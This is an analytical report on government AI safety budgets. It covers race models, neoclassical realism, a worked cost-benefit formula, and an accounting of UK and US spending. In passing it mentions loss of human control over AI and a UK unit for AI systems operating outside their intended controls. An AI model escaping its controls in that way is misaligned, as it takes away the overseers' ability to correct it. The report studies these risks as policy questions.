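# Why States Under-Respond or Over-Respond to Competitive Pressure on AI Safety Investment

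## The question: two dangers and one budget

Safety investment is the public money, staff and computing power that a government spends on finding, measuring and reducing the dangers of AI systems. The best-known examples are two small public bodies, one American and one British. The American one, a unit of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the gap at almost six to one, counting a loan toward the American total. By either estimate, the United States, which produces the world's best AI models, spends far less on testing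 them than Britain, which produces few.

Competition with China is the obvious explanation, because a government that fears losing a race has a motive to neglect caution. But Britain also wants to gain from AI, and in October 2026 its government announced another £120 million for AISI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes the official economic reasoning that the country will profit from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand the threats that come with it. Ambition seems to have raised safety investment in Britain but done little to raise it in the other country.

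### Rival threat and hazard

Leaders may worry about either of two dangers from AI. One is the rival threat, the harm they expect if another state pulls ahead. The other is the hazard, the harm the technology itself may cause, whoever builds it. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is a hazard whether a Californian or a Chinese company trained it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a contest between the United States and China to build AI that surpasses human abilities. A country might lose the race, the race might set off a war, or people might lose control of the AI. Losing the race is the rival threat, and losing control is the most extreme form of the hazard. War doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it would come from the competition itself and could result from haste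 on either side.

The distinction matters because a leader can take one danger seriously and ignore the other, and because the two call for conflicting remedies, speed against the rival and care against the hazard. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat by an adversary as worse than nuclear war. They warn that officials in an AI race could reason the same way and accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. Such officials could accept that the hazard is real and still consider falling behind worse.

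### Why competition can push spending either way

Competitive pressure is the incentive to put speed before caution because a rival may gain from one's delay. Rendall and colleagues describe the well-known way this lowers safety investment. Building powerful AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If each side places enormous value on building it first, both move time and resources from safety research to capability. Secrecy also grows, which hampers public debate and makes joint safety research harder. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone, because one developer's failure to control its AI could be enough to harm them all.

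An accident can also make a country lose its lead, if it has to take its best systems offline or if the public turns against the technology, though this risk gets less attention. A lead can in turn give a country time to be more careful. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead, part of which it could "cash in" for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would happen, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether the resulting systems would do what people intend.

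A little algebra shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *R* be the harm a government expects if its rival pulls ahead. Suppose that one more unit of safety investment raises the chance of that outcome by *d*, because it delays work at home, and lowers it by *a*, because it prevents accidents that would have set the country back. Rivalry then changes the value of that unit by

*R* × (*a* − *d*),

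on top of whatever the unit is worth as protection against the hazard itself. If *a* is larger than *d*, a more frightening rival is a reason to spend more on safety. If *d* is larger, it is a reason to spend less. Since *R* multiplies both terms, the size of the rival threat cannot settle which way the budget should move.

For a testing unit, *d* is probably small. A compulsory wait before release delays a company, but a testing team can examine models while developers keep working. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI firms has any legal duty to listen to the American center. Giving such an office another $10 million seems unlikely to make a country lose a race. Leaders may fear what the testers would find, because alarming results create demand for rules, and rules do cause delay. But that explanation depends on what leaders believe and whom they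 listen to. Competitive pressure alone explains a reluctance to regulate better than it explains a tiny testing budget.

### Too little and too much

A state under-responds when its safety investment is clearly below what the hazard warrants by a stated benchmark. The American center is the obvious candidate, but the comparison with Britain cannot prove under-response, because Britain may be spending too much, or both countries too little.

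A state can also over-respond to either danger. It over-responds to the rival when its capability spending (public money for making its AI more powerful or more widely used) or its haste exceeds what the real gap warrants, often to the detriment of safety. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If they are right, such a program would be an over-response, and it could provoke the race its backers wanted to win. If China is hiding its effort, the recommendation looks much more reasonable, but outsiders can only estimate what China is doing.

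Over-response to the hazard means adopting safety measures whose drawbacks outweigh the reduction in risk. A possible but contestable example is the Commerce Department's decision in 2026 to block Mythos and Fable, two models made by the American company Anthropic. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the department to work with the company on reopening access. Transformer, which reports the episode, does not call the block excessive. Judging the block would require knowing how much harm the loss of access caused and how much danger the block removed.

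The Mythos episode also shows why a single scale from reckless to cautious would mislead, since a government can under-respond in its budget while over-responding in a particular decision. The American center appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, yet its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders fought over among themselves. The government took a drastic step against the hazard but spent very little on the office best placed to judge whether that step made sense.

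### Why states do not simply balance

Structural realism, whose central text is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), is the standard theory of how states behave under outside pressure. Because there is no world government, each state must protect itself and watch how its power compares with that of others. When a dangerous state rises, the others should balance against it by arming, forming alliances, or both. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that states seek to preserve their relative power and may race because AI may transform the foundations of that power. The same premises can support the opposite advice. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) share the racing case's assumption that states are rational, well informed, and care above all about survival, but argue that for such states a race to superintelligence is self-defeating.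 Structural logic alone therefore does not imply that a government should neglect safety. Much depends on how large the government believes the hazard to be.

Many states under threat have not balanced, which is a problem for the theory. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller (2004) calls this underbalancing. States may fail to recognize a danger, choose not to react, or react in "paltry and imprudent ways". In his later book of the same title, he tests the idea on cases including interwar Britain and France, and attributes the failure to domestic politics, above all divided elites. Waltz had allowed for such cases, saying that his theory could describe the pressures on states but not how effectively any one state would respond.

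Neoclassical realism is an attempt to fill that gap. Rose (1998) coined the name in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, a review of several books that seemed to share an approach. The explanation starts with a state's relative material power, which sets the broad limits of its foreign policy. But there is no perfect "transmission belt" from power to policy. A state's response to outside pressure also depends on what its leaders perceive and what it can obtain from its society.

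The books under review illustrate this. On perception, Rose draws on Aaron Friedberg's earlier study of Britain around 1900. British officials judged their country's decline by simple numerical indicators that were familiar rather than suitable, and they responded haltingly as a result. By Schweller's account, Stalin made a more damaging mistake in 1939 when he overrated France and Britain, expected a long war of attrition in the west, and sided with Germany, although balancing against it would have served him far better. On the reach of the state, Fareed Zakaria asked why the United States, perhaps the richest country in the world by the late nineteenth century, passed up most of its chances to expand abroad. He answered that a weak federal government could not get men or money out of a rich society. He argues that the national power that matters in foreign policy is the part the government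 can extract for its purposes.

The approach covers over-response as well as under-response. Thomas Christensen studied Truman in 1947 and Mao in 1958, who each thought shifts in the balance of power required costly long-term mobilization but had trouble winning public support for it. The public was more readily persuaded by hostility between China and the United States, so to justify the mobilization, both leaders kept up or extended a conflict that neither needed. Something similar could happen with AI if a government found the Chinese threat a more persuasive reason for spending than any other, though the parallel is only suggestive.

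In *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy* (2009), Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman widened the list of domestic factors to include the state's capacity to extract and mobilize resources, the influence of interest groups, the state's autonomy from society and the cohesion of its elites. Their introduction illustrates the approach with the American reaction to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They argue that outside pressure explains the use of force against the Taliban and Al Qaeda in Afghanistan, since any president would have done the same. But they attribute the invasion of Iraq to the executive's dominance in national security, neoconservative advocates inside and outside the administration, and the hold of liberal ideals on American debate. They add that neoclassical realism is a family of theories rather than a single theory. The family includes Schweller's account of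 elite division and Taliaferro's work on how states draw resources from society.

This breadth is also a weakness, because an analyst with enough domestic factors to choose from can explain any budget once it is known. Rose makes a similar complaint about defensive realism, a rival school whose proponents expect states to show sensible restraint and add domestic causes ad hoc when states don't. The only real protection is to fix the benchmark and rate the domestic factors before looking at what a government spent.

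### An extension that needs testing

Neoclassical realists built their theories to explain grand strategy, alliances and military policy. A safety budget differs because it addresses a hazard rather than an adversary. Part of that hazard arises in a country's own laboratories, and no alliance will deter it. The theory also starts from relative power, which doesn't change when a danger falls on all states alike. Anyone who extends the theory to safety budgets has to show, rather than assume, either that an accident would shift the balance between rivals or that leaders respond to a threat from technology much as they respond to a threat from a state.

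*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports defense analyst Paul Scharre's argument that competition over AI fails the usual test for an arms race. AI is a diffuse, general-purpose technology that cannot be counted like a weapon, and growth in military spending on it is far below the abnormal rates of real arms races. He sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself alarm another. This makes it harder to tell how much outside pressure a government is under. It may also make the neoclassical version more useful than the structural one, since leaders who cannot count what a rival has must rely on what they believe about it.

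Existing neoclassical realist work on AI is of limited help because it is mostly about rivalry in capabilities. In *Algorithmic Bipolarity*, Şahin (2026) asks why the United States and China want similar military AI but organize its production differently. The United States uses a network of companies, universities and agencies, while China uses central planning and combines civilian and military work. Alexopoulos's (2026) master's thesis, *The Disruptive Force of Technology in International Relations*, proposes five hypotheses about the balance of power and the security dilemma, none of which concerns spending on safety. Şahin's contrast still matters for safety budgets, because a government that relies on private companies for its AI must also rely on them for access to the models it wants to test.

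## Setting a benchmark: how much safety spending would be proportionate

Calling a safety budget too small implies some idea of the right size. Because the money is meant to prevent harm, a state should spend on safety until one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. Comparing its budget with Britain's cannot identify that point. Last year's budget is no better a guide, because the hazard changes as models improve, and a fixed share of capability spending would tie the safety budget to a figure that may itself be excessive.

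To find the proportionate level of safety spending, it helps to treat the state as a single rational actor, with no ministries, parties or lobbies pursuing their own goals. No real government is like this, but neoclassical realists explain why governments depart from what such an actor would do, so they first need to know what that is. This imaginary state still has rivals, and they may give it a sound reason to spend less on safety. A cut made for that reason needs no domestic explanation, even if every country would be better off if none had made it.

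### Why a rational competitor cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

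A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity in this model is close to what a government would call the rival threat.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that gives up a sliver of safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e*. Against this, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The teams stop cutting where the gain equals the cost:

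*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity brings complete safety. Raising the number of teams to five, with full enmity, brings the chance of disaster to 80 percent. A higher *μ* always makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more and skimping on precautions gains less.

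Information about capabilities has a less obvious effect. Take two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 2. The formulas give no risk of disaster when the teams know neither capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. Teams that know neither have to choose for the average case. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. When enmity and *μ* are both low, however, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge.

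Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. States may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and drastically reduce safety. In their model the first effect tends to outweigh the second, so public information about capabilities is less risky than private information.

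### When a state can wait

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state advances randomly through three levels of knowledge, and at the top level the technology is safe. A state can deploy the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, but losing is worse for them when enmity is higher.

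Higher enmity never lowers the risk, but a closer race can raise or lower it, depending on what the laggard does while it is behind. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard's technology is too poor to give it much chance of winning, the laggard waits to deploy. Catching up then raises the risk, because both states begin to deploy. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology might still win, it deploys anyway. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely.

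This differs from the earlier model, where a state that can see its rival is close has a reason to drop precautions. The models differ in whether a state can gain by waiting. A state that is level with its rival can reasonably wait if waiting brings safer technology and a fair chance of winning with it, but not if safety work only slows it down. For AI, then, much depends on whether developers would learn anything useful about controlling their systems during a few months' delay.

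Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their numerical examples, with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version when each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above roughly 20 percent, neither does. Research that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous, even though each attempt would be safer, because both states would now deploy their most powerful version. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is drivers who speed up after fastening their seatbelts.

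It is unclear how much this should worry a finance ministry. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Dafoe and three colleagues, in which competitors trade safety against performance along a curve. Competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but a net increase in danger requires restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. Safety improvements do the most good among developers who already push performance to its limit, since they have no room to take more risk. Cautious developers may respond to a small improvement by becoming less cautious.

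These models are mostly about deployment, not budgets. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to the budget question by modeling competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance, and whose choices respond to the price of computing power. But in that model, spending on safety leaves a competitor less to spend on its own product's performance, which is hardly true of a government testing office.

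### How people behave in a laboratory race

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment with online volunteers and analyses data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each volunteer played a company racing against another. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The winner received a prize worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

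Players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's general taste for risk would affect their choices. Players were no more careful at 90 percent, and their taste for risk had no detectable effect. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it contained a much larger share of South Africans, so its higher rate of Unsafe choices may not be due to the lower risk alone.

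The clearest pattern was imitation. Players had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so (log-odds coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risks. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and loses significance when the analysis excludes each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is in the opposite direction. The researchers devised all of these analyses after seeing their predictions fail.

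Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how competition itself affects caution, and it is even weaker evidence of how states behave. The players were individuals competing for £2, without voters, intelligence services or finance ministries, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The finding about imitation does suggest examining whether governments respond more to what a rival does than to the size of the hazard.

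### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Competitors may go too fast because each company or country bears only part of the harm its haste might cause, and this may matter more than rivalry. They would have this reason to hurry even without a prize for coming first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the two causes using a model in which three AI companies choose how much computing power to put into making their systems more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything.

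Racing companies put half their computing power into capability and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a rule that bound all three companies and maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of that gap if it is done first, but only 39 percent if the companies already count the full harm that their own work may cause, for an average of 65 percent. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed three times its proper weight. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when done first and 20 percent when done second, for an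 average of 44 percent.

The contest matters in the model partly because Gan set its strength so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, a calibration Gan calls illustrative. Safety effort is also fixed, at 5 percent of computing power, so the model cannot predict how rivalry would change a safety budget, but it can show the effect of imposing a larger one. Raising the safety share to 25 percent lowers the danger in a race only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the companies respond by putting still more into capability. Under the common rule, the same share lowers the danger to about 4 percent.

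The result should be different for governments, because they don't collect the commercial prize and they answer for harm to a whole population, whereas these companies answer for a lost investment. A large country therefore takes more of the risk into account than a company does, though it may still ignore the risk to foreigners. The model is a reason to distinguish the standard of what is best for one state given its rivals from the standard of what all states would choose together. A state under-responds in the neoclassical realist sense when it falls short of the first standard.

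### A worked example

None of these models produces a budget in dollars. The example below does, but it is an illustration with invented inputs and not an estimate. A state chooses its safety spending *S* to make the following total as small as possible:

*p* × exp(−*S*/*k*) × *L* + (1 + *λ* + *d*) × *S*.

The first part is the expected loss from a catastrophe, which has probability *p* if the state spends nothing on safety and would cause a loss of *L*. Each additional *k* dollars of safety spending removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The second part is the cost of the spending. For each dollar, this includes the dollar itself, the damage *λ* that raising it in taxes does to the economy, and the expected harm *d* from slowing the country relative to its rival. If safety work protected the country's lead more than it slowed the country down, *d* would be negative.

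The best budget is the point at which the last dollar prevents exactly as much expected harm as it costs:

*S*\* = *k* × ln( *pL* / (*k* × (1 + *λ* + *d*)) ),

or zero if that number is negative. Let *L* be $10 trillion, about a third of a year's American output, which would be a terrible disaster but nowhere near extinction. Let *k* be $2 billion and *λ* be 0.3. If *p* is 1 percent and delay costs nothing, the expected loss is $100 billion and the state should spend about $7.3 billion.

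If there is a rival and *d* = 2, every dollar spent on safety does two dollars' worth of harm by letting the rival gain, and the best budget falls to about $5.4 billion. That value of *d* is a pessimistic assumption for a testing office. A rational state would make this cut of nearly $2 billion without any failure of perception or politics. If delay does no harm but leaders believe that *p* is 0.1 percent, they will aim for about $2.7 billion, and if they believe it is 0.01 percent, they will spend nothing. If the true figure is 1 percent, both of those budgets are under-responses, even if the leaders reason logically from their mistaken beliefs.

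The formula covers a single period without specifying its length, so $7.3 billion could be the budget for a year or for a decade. Spread over a decade, it comes to $730 million a year, which is still 73 times what the American testing center receives, although a proper count has to include other programs.

### Which lessons depend on the formula

The exponential curve is convenient, but nobody knows whether real safety work follows it. To check how much the choice of curve matters, we can keep the other inputs the same and let returns fade more slowly, so that spending *S* divides the risk by 1 + *S*/*k*.

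| Case | Best budget, exponential curve | Best budget, slower curve |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1%, *d* = 0 | $7.3 billion | $10.4 billion |
| *p* = 1%, *d* = 2 | $5.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| *p* = 0.1%, *d* = 0 | $2.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| *p* = 0.01%, *d* = 0 | zero | zero |

The size of rivalry's effect depends on the curve. Rivalry cuts the budget by about a quarter in one column and by more than two-fifths in the other, so the example cannot show that competition matters only a little. It also cannot show that beliefs matter more than rivalry, because it changes *p* tenfold but multiplies the cost of a safety dollar by only about 2.5.

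A more robust result is that believing the hazard to be a tenth of its true size cuts the budget exactly as much as a tenfold rise in the cost of safety. This holds on any curve where a given amount of spending removes a given fraction of the risk. In the example, *d* would have to be 11.7 to cut the budget as much as that mistake does.

The zero in the last row is much less robust. Both curves assume that the first dollar does only a modest amount of good, so no spending is justified when *p* is below a threshold, which is about 0.026 percent when *d* is zero. On the exponential curve, a budget of $10 million would be right only if *p* were almost exactly at that threshold. Real programs, however, may begin with cheap and effective measures. At a *p* of 0.01 percent, the expected loss is still $1 billion, and a $10 million testing program, which costs $13 million including the economic cost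 of taxation, pays for itself if it removes just 1.3 percent of the risk. A government unsure of *p* has a further reason to fund tests, because they help it estimate *p*.

*k* is the most doubtful input. At a *p* of 1 percent, if *k* is $200 million instead of $2 billion, safety is cheap and the best budget is about $1.2 billion. If *k* is $20 billion, the best budget is about $27 billion. If *k* is above roughly $77 billion, spending reduces risk so little that the state should spend nothing. A low budget could therefore reflect either great confidence in safety research or none at all. Risk compensation makes *k* larger because developers offset part of each safety improvement by taking more risk, so the government gets less safety for its money.

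### How published estimates compare

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, arrives at far larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most scenarios in his fuller model, it is worthwhile to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, Jones notes that the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

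Much of the gap between the $7.3 billion budget and Jones's estimates comes from the value placed on lives. If 340 million Americans would each pay $100,000 to escape a 1 percent risk, the total is $34 trillion, whereas the expected loss in the worked example is $100 billion. But using $34 trillion in the exponential formula raises the best budget only to about $19 billion. If money works as well as the example assumes, little risk is left to remove long before spending reaches 1 percent of GDP. Budgets on Jones's scale make sense only if returns diminish much more slowly, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a slide deck by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but describes huge uncertainty about the underlying numbers.

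Standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to make a case for higher spending, and the worked example uses it. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this analysis already implies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Democratic governments therefore don't need, in their view, to appeal to longtermism, which holds that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Longtermism can justify extreme sacrifices now, and Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy.

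The opposing view is that the risk is too small to justify much money. In one version, AI will not improve explosively. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, describe the philosopher David Thorstad's work as perhaps among the strongest sceptical work, and note the objection that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. In another version, there is some danger but speed is worth it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this trade-off in a short race where cutting corners makes developers 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, everyone does better when all developers cut corners. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would do better if all were cautious, but competition pushes them to cut corners. Regulation helps only in this range.

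Those thresholds are so high because racers in that model lose only their winnings in a setback. A government has to count dead citizens and damage to people who never entered the race, and its threshold is 0.026 percent on the worked example's figures. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of catastrophe between 5 and 10 percent, roughly 200 to 400 times that threshold. The surveyed researchers may be badly wrong, and they were not estimating the same quantity, since *p* is the risk if the government spends nothing. But doubting an intelligence explosion isn't enough to justify spending nothing. A sceptic must also think it very unlikely that less exotic systems could contribute to a disaster costing trillions, such as an engineered pandemic, or believe that public money can do almost nothing to prevent one.

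## Counting what governments spend on AI safety

Most comparisons of AI safety budgets look at individual offices rather than whole governments. The familiar comparison between the American testing center and AISI, for example, leaves out whatever else the two governments spend on the same dangers. A fairer count needs rules about which budget lines to include, because that choice can make almost any government look generous or negligent.

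### What belongs in the total

Government spending on AI safety most obviously includes the budgets of testing bodies such as AISI. It also includes research grants meant to understand, measure or control the dangers of AI systems, and the salaries of regulators' technical staff. If a regulator publishes only a headcount, an analyst can estimate the cost. For example, a hypothetical team of 50 engineers paid €150,000 each would cost €7.5 million a year. Defenses against AI-enabled attacks also count, but they are often much more expensive and serve a different purpose.

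For that reason it is best to report two totals. The narrow total covers money for examining or controlling AI systems themselves. The broad total adds money for protecting hospitals, power grids and public health from what people may do with AI. A government could spend heavily on securing its power grid without learning whether the newest models are safe.

Some programs serve several purposes. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This program gives academics computing power and data. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said they need such tools to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but much of the computing power will probably go to ordinary research. Unless the government publishes how much goes to safety, such a program should stay out of both totals.

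### Where the numbers go wrong

The most common mistake is to count announced money as money spent. In the United States, an authorization permits a program and may name a sum, but the program normally cannot spend money until Congress appropriates it. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the testing center, according to Roll Call, which sets a maximum. Another of Obernolte's bills would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount. It would be a mistake to report the bill's six-year total of $120 million as spending on AI testing, because the bill alone would not fund the center.

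British budget plans need similar care. DSIT, the science and technology department that funds AISI, warns that its planned research budgets to 2029/30 are a guide and may not match what it spends (DSIT 2025). The department can move money between years and withdraw it from programs that underperform.

Multi-year totals also mislead when compared with annual budgets. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for AISI, about 32 times the American center's annual budget. According to DSIT, that sum covers four years at £60 million each, so AISI's annual budget is about eight times the American center's. The £60 million is also a cut from the £66 million AISI had in 2025/26.

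Donated services can also inflate a public budget. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a new British laboratory as backed by "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". Only £100 million of that is public money. The rest comes from OpenAI and Anthropic as credits and model access rather than cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The credits may be very useful to the laboratory, but the companies set the prices used to value them, so they should be listed separately from government spending.

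Spending can be counted more than once when a program changes its name or is part of a larger one. The American center has had three names since its founding, and the House bill would have given it a fourth, so a search by name could count one office several times. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes the competition as the latest part of the support offered by Sovereign AI, an existing program. Adding the £100 million to that program's budget could count the same money twice.

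Sometimes it is hard to tell whether money is new. In the UK's June 2025 spending review, ministers pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A year later, the government published a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware that also included £750 million, of which £400 million was for supercomputer chips. The two £750 million sums may be the same money, although the government describes the chip purchase as a significant increase on previous plans.

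### The British package, line by line

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced most of the AI spending in its coming Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million for security, and Collins's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists the remaining items. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the itemized total at £621 million. On 28 October the Budget added £40 million for a unit to deal with rogue AI systems and £24 million for cyber security in public services (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

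| Budget line | Amount | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | narrow and broad |
| National Agentic Security Unit (28 October) | £40 million | narrow and broad |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | broad |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | broad |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | broad |
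| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | broad |
| Cyber security in public services (28 October) | £24 million | broad |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | capability |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million | capability |
| Local AI work under regional mayors | £30 million | capability |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | capability |
| Prize for AI in public policy | £15 million | capability |
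| Research on AI's economic impact | £23 million | neither |
| **Total** | **£685 million** | **narrow £160 million, broad £479 million** |

A headline figure of $800 million for AI security therefore needs to be broken down. Two-thirds of the £621 million announced on 24 October was for security, and less than a fifth, the £120 million for AISI, was for examining AI systems themselves. Koopman puts the final package at more than £700 million. A separate £10 million a year for research on jobs may partly explain the difference from £685 million.

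Several of these classifications are debatable. The National Agentic Security Unit belongs in the narrow total because it will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, but it will handle incidents rather than test models before release. Medical countermeasures and better cyber security in hospitals would be worth buying even if AI did not exist, and excluding them reduces the broad total from £479 million to £390 million. The Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies, so part of it is industrial policy.

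### Over how many years?

HM Treasury does not state the period covered by any of the security funding lines. The only multi-year line with a stated period is for economic research. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Economics Institute will receive £23 million over three years.

AISI's annual budget depends on which years the additional £120 million covers. The budget will be £180 million if the money all arrives in a single year, £100 million if it covers the three financial years from April 2027, and £90 million if it covers all four years of the existing plan. At the exchange rate that Collins gives, the old budget of £60 million is worth about $80 million, which matches the 8-to-1 gap reported by ABC News. That comparison evidently leaves out the October increase. With the increase, the gap is between 12 to 1 and 24 to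 1, depending on the years covered, which the announcement does not specify.

A cautious way to annualize the package is to assume that all the new money falls within the four-year plan ending in March 2030. The narrow total is then £400 million (£240 million already planned for AISI plus the new £160 million), or £100 million a year. The broad total is about £180 million a year.

Both figures are probably too low, because other public bodies also fund safety research. In DSIT's plans, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has a budget of £9.2 billion for 2026/27. If half a percent of that went to AI safety, it would add £46 million a year.

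British capability spending is harder to estimate. The AI Opportunities Action Plan has a budget of £2 billion for 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine, and Civil Service World reports that this includes AISI's £240 million. The remaining £1.76 billion pays for computing power, support for British AI companies, training and wider use of AI. UKRI has committed another £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government. With the £183 million of capability lines from October, capability spending comes to about £886 million a year, and the narrow safety total is 11 percent of that.

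That percentage is rough. If UKRI's money is part of the £2 billion, capability spending is £486 million a year and the ratio is 21 percent. If there is no overlap and the whole £1.1 billion hardware plan is new money for the same four years, capability spending is £1.16 billion a year and the ratio is 9 percent.

### The United States

The American testing center accounts for at most $10 million of government spending on AI safety in fiscal 2026. Actual spending may be lower, since ABC News reports that staff have left and the center has no permanent director.

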